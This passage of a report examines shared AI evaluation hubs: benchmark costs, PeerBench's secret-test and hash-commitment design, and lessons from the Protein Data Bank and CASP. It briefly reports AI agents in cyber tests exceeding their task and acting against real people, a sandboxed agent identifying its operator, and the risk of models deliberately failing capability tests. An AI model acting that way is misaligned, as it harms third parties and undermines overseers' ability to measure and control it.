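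Twenty groups that each wanted to test on four types of robot arm would need 80 arms in total. A shared site could start with four and buy more as the queue grew. It would also need only one set of cameras and test objects, and one team to put the objects back after every attempt. Its scores would be more comparable too, because different laboratories would find it hard to reproduce each other's lighting and object positions.

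How much money this saves is unclear. Lai and colleagues compared robot benchmarks and found that most papers don't report budgets, working hours or robot time in a form that allows comparison. They also warn that automation tends to move costs from building a benchmark to checking and maintaining it. A shared robot site would need the same maintenance every day, and its robots couldn't be copied to meet high demand, as containers can.

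Software tests lack this advantage because a container runs on almost any rented computer, so twenty groups can use the same cloud without sharing a building. Savings on software tests have to come from running fewer of them or sharing the engineering work.

### What an evaluation costs

The price depends heavily on what the agent has to do. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collects these figures for testing one system on a whole benchmark:

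| Benchmark | What the system does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the computations in 45 papers | $2 to $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software bugs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions with the help of tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| The Well | Trains one new design on 16 scientific datasets | about $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
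| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers from scratch | about $9,500 |

The ranges are wide because models and scaffolds differ in price, and spending more doesn't reliably improve the score. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold reached 40% for $1,577, while another reached 42% for $171. A leaderboard that publishes only accuracy would show them as nearly equal.

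The Well is an extreme case because evaluating a design means training it. Its rules call for five learning rates on each of 16 datasets, or 80 training runs of 12 hours each on an H100, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA. Someone who invents a new design and trains it once must then pay 80 times as much to evaluate it.

These prices are somewhat out of date because most of the runs used models from 2025. O'Shei's figure of $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from different tests, so it isn't directly comparable, but at that price, 21,730 attempts would cost about $577,000.

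Older benchmarks were easier to shorten. Researchers could cut the computing for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best general method in the EvalEval post selects tasks that 30 to 70% of past systems have solved, and it achieves only a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. According to the post, there is no known general method for benchmarks like The Well. AISI's optstop tool saves computing in a different way, by repeating tests whose results are still uncertain and stopping those whose estimates are precise enough.

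### Who pays?

Whoever wants a result usually pays for it, so the field pays for the same result several times. In the EvalEval post's example, an AI company buys a full set of HAL runs, an academic group reproduces part of it, an auditor tests the versions it cares about, and a journalist checks the leaderboard. Few of them publish their results for individual tasks, which the next group could reuse.

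The burden is very uneven. For an AI company that spends $50 million or more on training, $10,000 for a benchmark is a minor expense. One GAIA run may cost a university group more than a doctoral student's annual travel budget. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost over $150,000. If only the developers can afford reliable measurements, outsiders will have to accept the developers' own scores or publish noisy ones. This may be a stronger reason for public money than the duplication.

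The post suggests sharing detailed results in the Every Eval Ever format. It claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening benchmarks. The post's own figures make this doubtful for agents, since using every result twice halves the cost, while choosing tasks of medium difficulty cuts it by 50% to 70%. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks that nobody knows how to shorten, and reuse also avoids discarding any tasks.

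A hub could keep the benefit of independent reruns by running each test twice, in two places, and publishing both sets of results. If four organisations each pay $9,500 for the same PaperBench evaluation, they spend $38,000, whereas two shared runs would cost $19,000. But the four would first have to agree on the scaffold and settings, and an auditor might reasonably refuse to rely on a run that the developer had helped pay for.

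### Security as a cost of concentration

A central facility would collect things that attackers want, such as unpublished questions and access to unreleased models. It would also run agents to test their dangerous abilities.

In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people and organisations during a test of their cyber abilities. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the three changes it promised before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. By 1 October AISI had finished the first phase and could resume most of its evaluations.

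Other evaluators could keep running such tests during AISI's pause, although a fault in widely shared software might have stopped them too. If AISI had been the only place that ran these tests, the pause would have stopped all of them. A hub would therefore need at least one backup site, preferably with a different security setup.

Spreading the tests over many small groups is also risky. AISI's incident was one of several in the sector in 2026, so it doesn't show that large evaluators are especially careless. A national institute can call on specialists to watch its tests and redesign its systems, which a university group with a few rented machines probably can't do. Good isolation is hard even for specialists. In April, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform, and despite the precautions the agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity.

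Ordinary coding benchmarks don't need this level of protection. A hub could let people run them on any suitable cloud while restricting dangerous tests to a few secure sites, each with the staff and authority to stop a run.

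## How could a shared body keep tests secret and scores honest?

PeerBench, a prototype from Wohnig and colleagues, is the most detailed design for a hub that keeps its tests secret until models have taken them. It borrows from supervised exams for people, such as the American SAT. Outside contributors write private tests and lock their content before any model takes them. The platform later publishes each test with the models' answers so anyone can check the scores.

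### Why hide the questions?

The main reason to keep tests secret is contamination, which is hard to avoid once a benchmark is public. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found an overlap of more than 45% on question-answering benchmarks, and an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in masked MMLU answers 57% of the time, well above chance.

A benchmark's owner can keep the questions private, as Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboards, but then outsiders can't tell whether the questions are fair or the scoring is right. A government laboratory that holds hidden data has less reason to favour a particular company, but people still have to trust it. Blind prediction contests in biology avoid much of the problem because the answers come from unpublished experiments. PeerBench keeps a test secret while it counts towards scores and publishes it afterwards.

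Wohnig and colleagues also want to stop selective reporting. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the best result, the reported score will be about 58% on average. PeerBench gives each model one attempt at each test. A developer could still register ten slightly different versions of a model, so the hub would need a rule about what counts as a new model.

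Allowing only one attempt makes scores depend more on luck. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ran four models of similar size 50 times each under matching settings. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, two of the models differed by only 0.1 points on average, and comparing single runs reversed their order 40% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult science questions, single-run comparisons reversed the order 10% to 42% of the time, depending on the pair of models. A hub that allows one official attempt should therefore publish a margin of error with every score.

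### Choosing the questions that models fail

The PeerBench paper's other complaint is biased question selection, and its example is Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published these 2,500 very hard academic questions in January 2025. Leading models tried each question before its author could submit it, and the organisers rejected questions that the models answered correctly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Wohnig and colleagues say the filter used five models, and argue that the exam unfairly penalises those five and gives any new model an artificial advantage.

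They are right that the filter can create a bias, but its size depends on how similar the models are. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions, models A and B can each answer 500 of them, and only A is in the filter. The exam then consists of the 500 questions that A can't answer, so A scores zero. B's score depends on how many questions both models can answer:

| Questions that both can answer | A's score on the exam | B's score on the exam |
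|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 0% | 50% |
| 400 | 0% | 20% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% |

Wohnig and colleagues compare Humanity's Last Exam to a test made only of questions that one model solves and the other fails. That corresponds to the top row, which is too extreme, because the exam's organisers removed questions that the filter models could answer but did not look for questions that some rival could answer. Language models are trained on similar data and tend to fail the same questions, so the lower rows are probably more realistic.

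The example also assumes that a model always succeeds or always fails on a given question. But a model might have a 20% chance of answering a question correctly and fail when the organisers test it. It would still have a 20% chance the next time, so the filter models can score above zero on the finished exam.

The bias matters most when comparing a filter model with a newer one. It matters less for two models released later, although a direct successor to a filter model may share some of its weaknesses. The bias also affects what the absolute scores mean. Phan and colleagues took the low scores at release as evidence of a significant gap between AI and human experts. There probably was such a gap, but the organisers had removed the questions that would have made it look smaller.

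Filtering also concentrates mistakes, a drawback the PeerBench paper doesn't discuss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the filter models can answer 90% of the other 980. The filter leaves 98 sound questions and nearly all of the 20 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 17%. Phan and colleagues cite a July 2025 finding that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

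PeerBench would not fully prevent this kind of selection. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that contributors can pick questions for or against any model that already exists. A contributor could, for example, privately try 1,000 questions on existing models and submit the 100 that suit a favourite. The only sure protection is to write the test before the model comes out.

### Fixing a test without showing it

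If a test is secret, its author could change it after seeing how the models did. PeerBench prevents this with a hash commitment.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. With the common function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same output. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output, or to find two inputs with the same output.

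A contributor can compute the hash of a test and give the hash to the platform before any model runs. The hash doesn't reveal the questions. When the platform publishes the test months later, anyone can compute the hash again, and if even one comma has changed, the two hashes won't match.

Hashing alone doesn't hide short secrets well, because other people can guess them. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose that AI judges commit to the scores they give. If the score is a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The judge therefore adds a long random string, called a salt, to the score before hashing, and later reveals both.

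Checking a secret test also requires public randomness. Suppose reviewers want to inspect 20 of 100 questions while the rest stay hidden. The contributor could pick only ones that look fine, and if the platform's staff choose instead, everyone has to trust them. A public randomness service, such as drand, publishes a new number at short, regular intervals, and no single party can predict or control it. The contributor first commits to the test. Then a program uses the next published number to pick the 20 questions, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

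### One round of PeerBench

A test passes through these steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Registration | Contributors, reviewers and developers register with credentials such as a university email address. Contributors and reviewers pay a deposit. |
| Submission | A contributor submits a private test and a program that scores the answers. The platform records a hash commitment to both. |
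| Model runs | Each registered model takes the test once. The contributor stores the answers and computes the scores. |
| Random reveal | Reviewers see a small random part of the test, for instance as images, which are harder to copy than text. |
| Peer review | At least three randomly assigned reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. |
| Scoring | The platform gives the test a weight and recalculates the models' averages. |
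| Publication | When the test retires, the platform publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews. |
| Reputation | The platform updates the standing of the contributor and the reviewers. |

The platform keeps many tests live at once but fixes their number, so each new test replaces an old one. It retires tests with zero weight first, then the oldest. A retired test never counts towards the score of a model that arrives later.

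Someone who submits malicious tests, or whose ratings systematically differ from everyone else's, can lose their deposit. Wohnig and colleagues call this "slashing" and would use the money to reward honest participants.

### How much would a random check catch?

Suppose a contributor commits to 100 questions, sees the results, and swaps 5 questions that a favoured model failed for 5 that it passed. The swap raises the model's score on the test by five points. Reviewers then see 20 random questions. The chance that they miss all five altered ones is

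(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

so they see at least one about 68% of the time. If the contributor alters only one question, they find it 20% of the time, and if the contributor alters ten, about 90%. A contributor who swaps five questions in each of three tests has only about a 3% chance of escaping every check.

Revealing more questions would catch more fraud, but a reviewer could leak any revealed question. The random reveal is only an early check. Once the platform publishes the whole test, anyone can find every altered question by checking the hash.

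Wohnig and colleagues write the commitment as one hash of the whole test and its scoring program, but nobody can verify a single hash from only 20 of the questions. To allow this kind of check, the contributor would need to commit to every question separately, or combine the separate hashes in a tree that allows partial checks. The hash also depends on the exact characters in the file, so reviewers who see only an image would probably have to rely on the platform's software to compare the hashes.

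A more serious limit is that a commitment shows only that a file hasn't changed. In PeerBench, the contributor stores the models' answers and computes the scores. A dishonest contributor could invent some of the answers, and reviewers who reran the scoring program on them would find nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues, whose system also uses commitments, say that their audit trail can't guarantee that an evaluator ran the test honestly.

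Catching false results requires running the model again. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator rerun 2% of all submissions, including at least one from each organisation per cycle. If the new result falls outside the reported margin of error, a governance body investigates. But an organisation that files one false result among 50 and has one random submission rerun would be caught only 2% of the time. PeerBench could add reruns by letting the platform query the models directly on a random sample of questions.

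### Weighting tests by quality

A model's PeerBench score is a weighted average, so good tests count for more than poor ones. Suppose a model takes three tests:

| Test | Quality weight | Model's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1.9 | | 1.13 |

The weighted average is 1.13 / 1.9, or about 0.59, while the plain average is about 0.68. The weighted average is the better summary if test C is sloppy or far too easy, but if the reviewers misjudged that test, the weighting wrongly lowers the model's score by about 0.09.

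The weights come from this formula:

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100)

If the result is negative, the weight is zero. Quality is the average of the reviewers' ratings, with ratings from reviewers of good standing counting more. A contributor's reputation is the sum of the quality ratings of all their tests, plus bonuses for credentials such as a Google Scholar profile.

Because reputation is a sum, a contributor can build it through quantity. Two hundred tests with a rating of 1 give a reputation of 200, which is the most the formula counts and adds 0.6 to the weight of the contributor's next test. If reviewers rate that test −0.5 on average, its weight is −0.35 + 0.6 = 0.25, so a test that reviewers consider bad still affects every model's score. A newcomer's test with the same rating would get no weight. An average rating per test would probably measure reputation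 better than a sum.

Wohnig and colleagues present the formula as one possibility, open to change, and ask other researchers to analyse how participants might exploit the system. The scoring rule, which determines what every published number means, is therefore unfinished.

### Reviewers who agree with each other

PeerBench measures a reviewer's reputation by the correlation between their ratings and the final consensus. This encourages careful work if most reviewers are careful, but it can also lower the reputation of a reviewer who notices a mistake the others missed.

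Suppose the other reviewers rate five tests 2, 1, 1, 0 and 2. An expert agrees on the first four but rates the last −1 after discovering that its answer key is wrong. If we treat the others' ratings as the consensus, the expert's correlation with it is about 0.1. Rating the last test 2 would have made the correlation 1.0, so an expert who cared only about reputation would have done that.

Reviewers can also copy easily, since they can see the ratings already given to the same test. A lazy reviewer can wait for two ratings to appear and submit something similar. The commit-and-reveal procedure of Pardasani and Singh would help, because nobody would see anyone else's rating until everyone had committed to their own.

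Pardasani and Singh designed the procedure for a different bias, in which a judge changes its score when told which model wrote an answer. They had seven AI models grade answers to 58 questions, once without the author's name and once with it. On political questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT OSS 120B's answers 1.56 points higher when the name was shown. On questions about the contest over computer chips, GLM 5.1 scored Sarvam M's answers 7 points higher.

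This is weak evidence of a general bias, because only three of the 36 pairings of judge and author in their two main tables are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. But their point about verification doesn't depend on the size of the bias. Someone who runs an evaluation can claim that the judges didn't know who the authors were, and outsiders usually can't check. A commitment at least proves that a judge fixed its score before the official reveal, though the judge might still have recognised the author's style.

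Reviewers could also collude. If 20% of them do and the platform picks three reviewers at random for each test, colluders will be the majority on about 10% of tests. If 40% collude, that rises to about 35%. Colluders would also agree with each other, which may raise their reputations and give their ratings more influence.

Wohnig and colleagues expect to detect collusion by looking for contributors whose tests give unusual scores. But an honest specialist's tests may also give unusual scores. If a model does badly on most tests but is excellent at Polish contract law, the only contributor who tests Polish contract law would look suspicious. Yang and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that coordinated reports can agree closely and still be biased. Their own collaborative system gave less scattered scores than a central evaluator in 22 of 25 comparisons. Averaging several reports would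 tend to reduce scatter anyway, so this result doesn't show that the scores were more honest.

The deposits are unlikely to deter the people with the most to gain. With a 68% chance of detection, a cheat who deposits $1,000 loses $680 on average. A leaderboard position could be worth far more than that to a company. Pardasani and Singh point to NVIDIA's loss of $589 billion in market value on one day in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. They blame R1's benchmark claims, though its reported training cost of less than $6 million probably alarmed investors more. PeerBench requires deposits from contributors and reviewers but not from developers, who could repay a contributor's lost deposit.

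### Secret only until the first query

PeerBench's principles call for a sealed environment that is identical for every model. In the prototype, however, developers keep their models on their own servers and the platform sends the questions there, so developers could read the questions.

The first model to take a test can't have trained on it, but its developer receives the questions and the test stays in the live pool. Suppose the pool holds 200 tests and the platform replaces the ten oldest every week. If the developer releases a new model eight weeks later, its servers will already have received 120 of the 200 tests. Those tests take another 12 weeks to leave the pool. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this and call a new model's early score preliminary.

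The proposal also includes a fairer arrangement, in which the platform tests all registered models at the same time on the same unseen questions and then never reuses those questions. A developer that receives the questions during one exam therefore gains no advantage in the next. The prototype prioritizes immediate scoring because developers want quick feedback, but the plan is to reserve some tests for these joint exams. The leaderboard would show which kind of score each model has.

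Joint exams use up good questions quickly. A monthly exam of 1,250 questions would need 15,000 new questions a year, six times as many as Humanity's Last Exam contains. Every test also needs at least three reviewers. If contributors can't keep up, the platform has to hold fewer exams, use smaller ones with larger margins of error, or accept weaker questions. AI could write some of the questions, but those written by one company's model might suit that company's other models.

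Models tested in different joint exams are also harder to compare. If one model scores 62% in March and another 65% in April, the April exam may have been easier. School exam boards deal with this by repeating some questions from year to year, but PeerBench can't repeat a question once it is public. It could run some older models in every exam as a fixed point of comparison, as long as their developers keep them available.

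### Replies to the critics

Wohnig and colleagues answer four objections to their proposal.

Some researchers worry that hidden tests would slow progress, because public datasets let anyone find out why a model fails. The proposed solution is to keep old benchmarks and retired questions open for practice and base the official score on fresh questions. The data science site Kaggle runs competitions with a similar split. This is a good solution, and it adds little work, since the platform publishes retired tests anyway.

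Others ask how anyone can know that secret questions are fair. Wohnig and colleagues propose an exam board with rotating members from several institutions, statistics on each test's topics and difficulty, and full publication of each test once it is retired. The board would probably help, but their detailed workflow gives it no role. Instead, a central server runs the pool, assigns reviewers, updates reputations and acts against misbehaviour, so whoever operates the server has a lot of power.

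To cover costs, they suggest modest submission fees, with public funding for academics. This seems realistic for tests with short questions and answers but looks much harder for agents, since testing one system on PaperBench costs about $9,500. They also suggest that developers could submit their models in containers, which would keep the questions off the developers' servers but require developers to trust somebody else with the weights.

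The last objection is that a slower exam would discourage the playful competition that sometimes leads to discoveries. Wohnig and colleagues accept the delay in exchange for a more reliable certificate. They also expect that researchers who don't know what the exam will contain will work on more general methods. This is plausible, but the paper contains no experiments to support it.

### PeerBench since October 2025

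A prototype has been online since the paper appeared, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. Pkg Stats' *peerbench SDK*, a page about the project's software package, listed version 0.0.12 and 426 downloads in May 2026. The package helps programmers define a test case, send it to a model and record the response and score. It is closer to a common interface and result format than to a secure exam. Its documentation doesn't mention deposits, commitments, random reveals or peer review, and it leaves the handling of private content to developers who build applications with the package. The PeerBench website may have some of these features in its own code.

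Forest AI's *AI Validation Infrastructure* describes the platform as live and open source. Forest AI's chief executive, Ruben Wolff, and chief technology officer, Mikołaj Glinka, helped write the PeerBench paper. The company also offers private test data for insurance and medicine, and software for businesses testing their own AI systems. The PeerBench site is supposed to be a non-profit community project. Even so, a hub that certifies models would need clear rules to separate it from a company that sells evaluation products.

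Some of the design seems to come from the company's earlier work. Forest Protocols' *forest AI* describes a network in which validators test AI services and participants who cheat lose their deposits. The network doesn't give more votes to people who hold more of its digital tokens, because its developers consider that system prone to corruption. PeerBench likewise bases influence on reputation, not on the size of a deposit.

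Forest AI advertises its approach as a "NeurIPS'25 validated methodology", but NeurIPS accepted the paper as a contribution to a debate. Acceptance doesn't show that the deposits deter cheating or that the ratings identify good tests. No public figures seem to exist on how many people review tests or how often the checks have caught someone, and no published criticism seems to discuss PeerBench by name. It would be useful to plant altered questions and invented answers in some tests and count how many the reviewers find.

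## What do shared facilities in biology and physics show?

PeerBench has hardly any track record, but scientists in other fields have run shared facilities for decades. Biologists have collected protein structures in one archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), since 1971. Since 1994 they have also held a blind test of structure prediction called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Physicists process data from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, on a worldwide grid of computing centres. Each facility resembles a different part of an evaluation hub:

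| | Protein Data Bank | CASP | LHC computing grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people share | An archive and a file format | Unpublished questions and a common score | Computers and the software that connects them |
| Who governs it | A partnership of data centres | Organisers, with separate assessors | Boards of funders, experiments and computing centres |
| Who pays | Public funders in each region | Mainly a US government grant | Each country, for its own centres |
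| Why people take part | Journals require it | Reputation and publications | Their physicists need the results |
| Closest part of a hub | Result format | Secret tests | Execution environment |

### The Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. The archive of protein structures opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States with seven structures, and deposits were voluntary. Berman, Vallat and Lawson recount in *The data universe of structural biology* (2020) that the archive's head wrote letters to researchers to encourage them to send in their data.

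In the 1980s many researchers decided that encouraging people to deposit data wasn't enough. Nearly 200 of them signed a petition in favour of it, and some lobbied the journals. After years of committee discussions, the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989. Almost all journals that publish such structures now refuse papers whose authors haven't deposited them.

The guidelines asked authors for atomic positions but made it optional to deposit the structure factors, the X-ray measurements behind those positions. The archive didn't require structure factors until 2008, so for decades it often couldn't check a structure against the measurements. AI evaluation has a similar gap, since most published scores come without item-level results.

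After the measurements became mandatory and some structures were suspected of being fraudulent, a task force ran checks on the whole archive, which then held about 70,000 entries. Its recommendations led to the validation report, which shows how well a structure fits the measurements and how it ranks against the rest of the archive. Many journals now ask for this report with the manuscript, so reviewers can spot problems before publication.

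Changing the file format took even longer. The original format had lines of 80 characters, the width of a punched card, which limited the number of atoms in a file, so researchers had to split large structures, such as ribosomes, over several files. A committee published a replacement, mmCIF, in 1997, but many users objected because the old format was easy to read and hundreds of programs depended on it. The developers of the main programs did not agree to switch until 2011, and the archive required the new format for X-ray structures from 2019.

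The archive is running out of four-character identifiers and will stop issuing them in July 2027, according to Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*. New entries will then have longer identifiers that don't fit into the old format, thirty years after the committee published the replacement for that format. This history suggests that Every Eval Ever should first persuade the developers of the big harnesses. If Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness all wrote their results in the common format, most evaluators would adopt it without having to choose it.

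The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), a partnership founded by centres in the United States, Europe and Japan, has run the archive since 2003. Each centre has its own funders and website. They all distribute the same data, but only the American centre can write to the master copy, as wwPDB explains. The partners therefore never have to reconcile three versions of the archive.

The founding agreement excluded software, and each centre at first processed new structures with its own system. *Announcing the launch of Protein Data Bank China as an Associate Member* (Xu, Velankar and colleagues, 2023) dates the common system to 2015, twelve years after the agreement. It also reports that China joined as an associate member in 2022, and that its first two curators trained in Osaka for two months before they processed structures from their own country. A hub with several test sites could similarly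 train a new site's staff at an established one.

The American centre has $49.4 million from five federal funders to last through 2028, according to Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*. That is roughly $10 million a year, which looks small beside the cost of replacing the archive's contents. *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* puts that cost at more than $23 billion. The archive held about 230,000 structures at the time, so replacing them would cost about $100,000 each.

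The case for such spending is weaker for AI scores because they lose value faster. A correct protein structure from 1971 is still correct, but a score for a model that its developer has since withdrawn is mostly of historical interest. AI evaluators also lack the power that journals have over structural biologists, who need publications. An AI company can announce a model on its own website and leave out whatever it likes. Conferences could demand item-level results from academics, but pressure on companies would have to come from others, such as large customers or regulators.

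### CASP and its common score

CASP tests predictions of protein structures that nobody has published yet. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they expect to make public soon. The organisers release each protein's amino acid sequence, research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental result. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts of the contest they judge, and participants may not contact them directly. Any group that doesn't describe its method in an abstract gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference.

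In the 2024 round, 110 research groups competed on 101 targets from 56 laboratories in 15 countries and submitted over 128,000 predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

The traditional score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far each amino acid is from its true position. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre. As *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* explains, the score averages the results for four distances:

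GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 100, the score is 82.5.

A more obvious measure would be the root-mean-square distance, which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. But it gives too much weight to a few large errors. Suppose prediction A places 90 of 100 amino acids within 0.5 Å and gets a loose end of 10 wrong by 20 Å, while prediction B gets every amino acid wrong by 5 Å:

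| | Root-mean-square distance (lower is better) | GDT_TS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction A | 6.3 Å | 90 |
| Prediction B | 5.0 Å | 25 |

The root-mean-square distance favours B, although A is almost entirely right and would be far more useful to most biologists.

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT of 92.4. On the hardest proteins its median was 87, which was 25 points ahead of the next best predictions. The organisers worried that DeepMind might have cheated. To check, Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, gave DeepMind a protein whose structure his laboratory had been unable to solve, so there was no answer to leak. AlphaFold's prediction was good enough to help the laboratory make sense of its data. AI evaluators seldom have such a convincing way to resolve a suspicion of contamination.

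### How much of AlphaFold's success was due to CASP?

CASP made the result believable. A company that had tested its own program on proteins it had chosen would have had much more trouble convincing biologists. CASP probably also attracted talent to the problem by setting a clear goal and recording progress.

But AlphaFold 2 also learned from the structures in the PDB, and the archive may have mattered more than the contest. RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, offers a rough comparison. CASP has tested RNA predictions since 2022 under much the same rules. In 2024 the best deep learning methods still did no better than traditional ones, and nearly all predictions were poor when there was no related structure to copy from. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the PDB contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. RNA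 has also had less time in the contest, and its structures may be harder to predict. Still, the comparison suggests that a good test can't produce a breakthrough without enough data.

CASP has also had to deal with saturation. Scores for single proteins have hardly moved since 2020, mainly because the best predictions match the experimental structures to within about the experimental error. The organisers have responded by looking for harder targets, such as antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise. As a rule of thumb, CASP asks laboratories to propose proteins that the newer AlphaFold 3 struggles to predict.

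This is the same kind of selection that Wohnig and colleagues criticised in Humanity's Last Exam. It probably has only a limited effect on the ranking, because most of the successful groups build on some version of AlphaFold. But it makes average scores hard to compare between rounds, so a lower average in 2026 wouldn't mean that the methods had become worse.

### A famous contest on a small grant

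CASP costs little to run. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists a grant of $638,990 for 2024, or about $1.3 million for a two-year round if the other year was similar. The experiments behind its test questions, called targets, cost far more. If a target costs as much as the average PDB entry, the laboratory work for the 101 targets of 2024 cost about $10 million, which CASP didn't have to pay. The laboratories do the experiments for their own research, and CASP offers them co-authorship of papers in return for early access to the results.

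Despite this low cost and the fame of AlphaFold, CASP nearly closed in 2025. Its grant ended on 31 May, and the organisers had not secured a renewal. They still held the 17th round in 2026, and CASP's website still lists the same part of the US National Institutes of Health as its sponsor. D3R, which ran similar tests on how drugs bind to proteins, is no longer active, and CASP has taken on some of its work. An AI hub that depended on a single grant could close just as easily, so it would need several funders or a reserve.

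### When nature writes the answer key

The usual objection to the comparison with CASP is that its fresh questions come from nature, which has no commercial interest in the score. Both points are largely right, but both need qualification.

CASP depends on laboratories that are willing to keep their results secret for some months. It has obtained 1,300 targets in sixteen rounds, but its organisers say that good ones have become harder to find since they narrowed the contest to difficult cases. Companies have also been slow to contribute. CASP first received test data from pharmaceutical companies in 2024, when Roche supplied three sets and Idorsia one.

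The participants also have a stake in the results. DeepMind is part of Google, and a good result helps its reputation. Governments care about the ranking too. China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated the 2026 results in a report by 毛 and 杨 (2026), *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. A joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and immune complexes. CASP's scientific advisory board includes John Jumper of Google DeepMind and David Baker, who both develop prediction methods. CASP can tolerate these interests because no participant decides what the right answer is.

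CASP's answers are also hard to obtain any other way. PeerBench's developers can read the questions on their own servers and could pay an expert to answer them. CASP's participants can read the questions too, but to learn the answer they would have to do the experiment themselves, and they seldom have the time or the material. The laboratory that solved the structure could still leak the answer, so CASP forbids papers and conference talks about a target until the predictions are in.

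Some AI tests could get their answers in a similar way. An evaluator could ask models to predict the result of an experiment that is still running, or to fix a software bug before the project's developers do. But no experiment can show whether an essay is well written or whether a chatbot should have refused a request. A hub would have to choose someone to decide what counts as right in those cases.

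CASP differs from AI evaluation in two more ways that get less attention. First, it takes place every two years, and the 2026 round lasted seven months from the first targets to the published results. AI companies replace their models so often that many entrants would be out of date before the conference. Second, everyone who enters CASP wants a high score, but in a test of dangerous abilities a developer may prefer a low one, and a model might deliberately fail. CASP's rules don't protect against deliberately low scores, because its organisers have never needed them to.

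### DREAM's lessons for biomedical AI

The DREAM challenges apply blind testing to many other questions in biology and medicine, including the toxicity of chemicals and the survival of cancer patients. The organisers withhold the correct answers and use them to score the entries. *Academic competitions* (2023) counts more than 60 challenges. Such challenges address what *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* calls the "self-assessment trap". Most researchers test their own algorithms, which gives them a conflict of interest and can hide serious weaknesses.

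In 2026, Gustavo Stolovitzky, who founded DREAM, and Julio Saez-Rodriguez, one of its directors, published recommendations with two colleagues for testing biomedical foundation models, which learn from large and varied collections of data and can perform many tasks. In an interview with Allueva y Álava (2026) in *Benchmarking*, Saez-Rodriguez says that developers should test their models while they build them, but somebody else should do the final evaluation on data the developers have never had access to. Otherwise, the same party develops the method, defines the test and judges the result.

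Saez-Rodriguez also warns that the conclusion can depend on the metric. On one common metric, early foundation models were no better than simple linear models at predicting how a cell reacts to having a gene switched off or to other changes. Later studies argued that deep learning models may do better than linear ones on other metrics. Independent testing wouldn't settle this disagreement, since two honest assessors who chose different metrics would still reach opposite conclusions. The DREAM researchers' answer is a catalogue of metrics that helps people choose one to suit the intended use. The conclusion's dependence on the metric is another reason for a hub to publish raw outputs.

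The recommendations come from people who run challenges and naturally believe in them. But alongside shared testing, Saez-Rodriguez lists good open data and public collections of usable models as necessary, and an evaluation hub would provide neither by itself.

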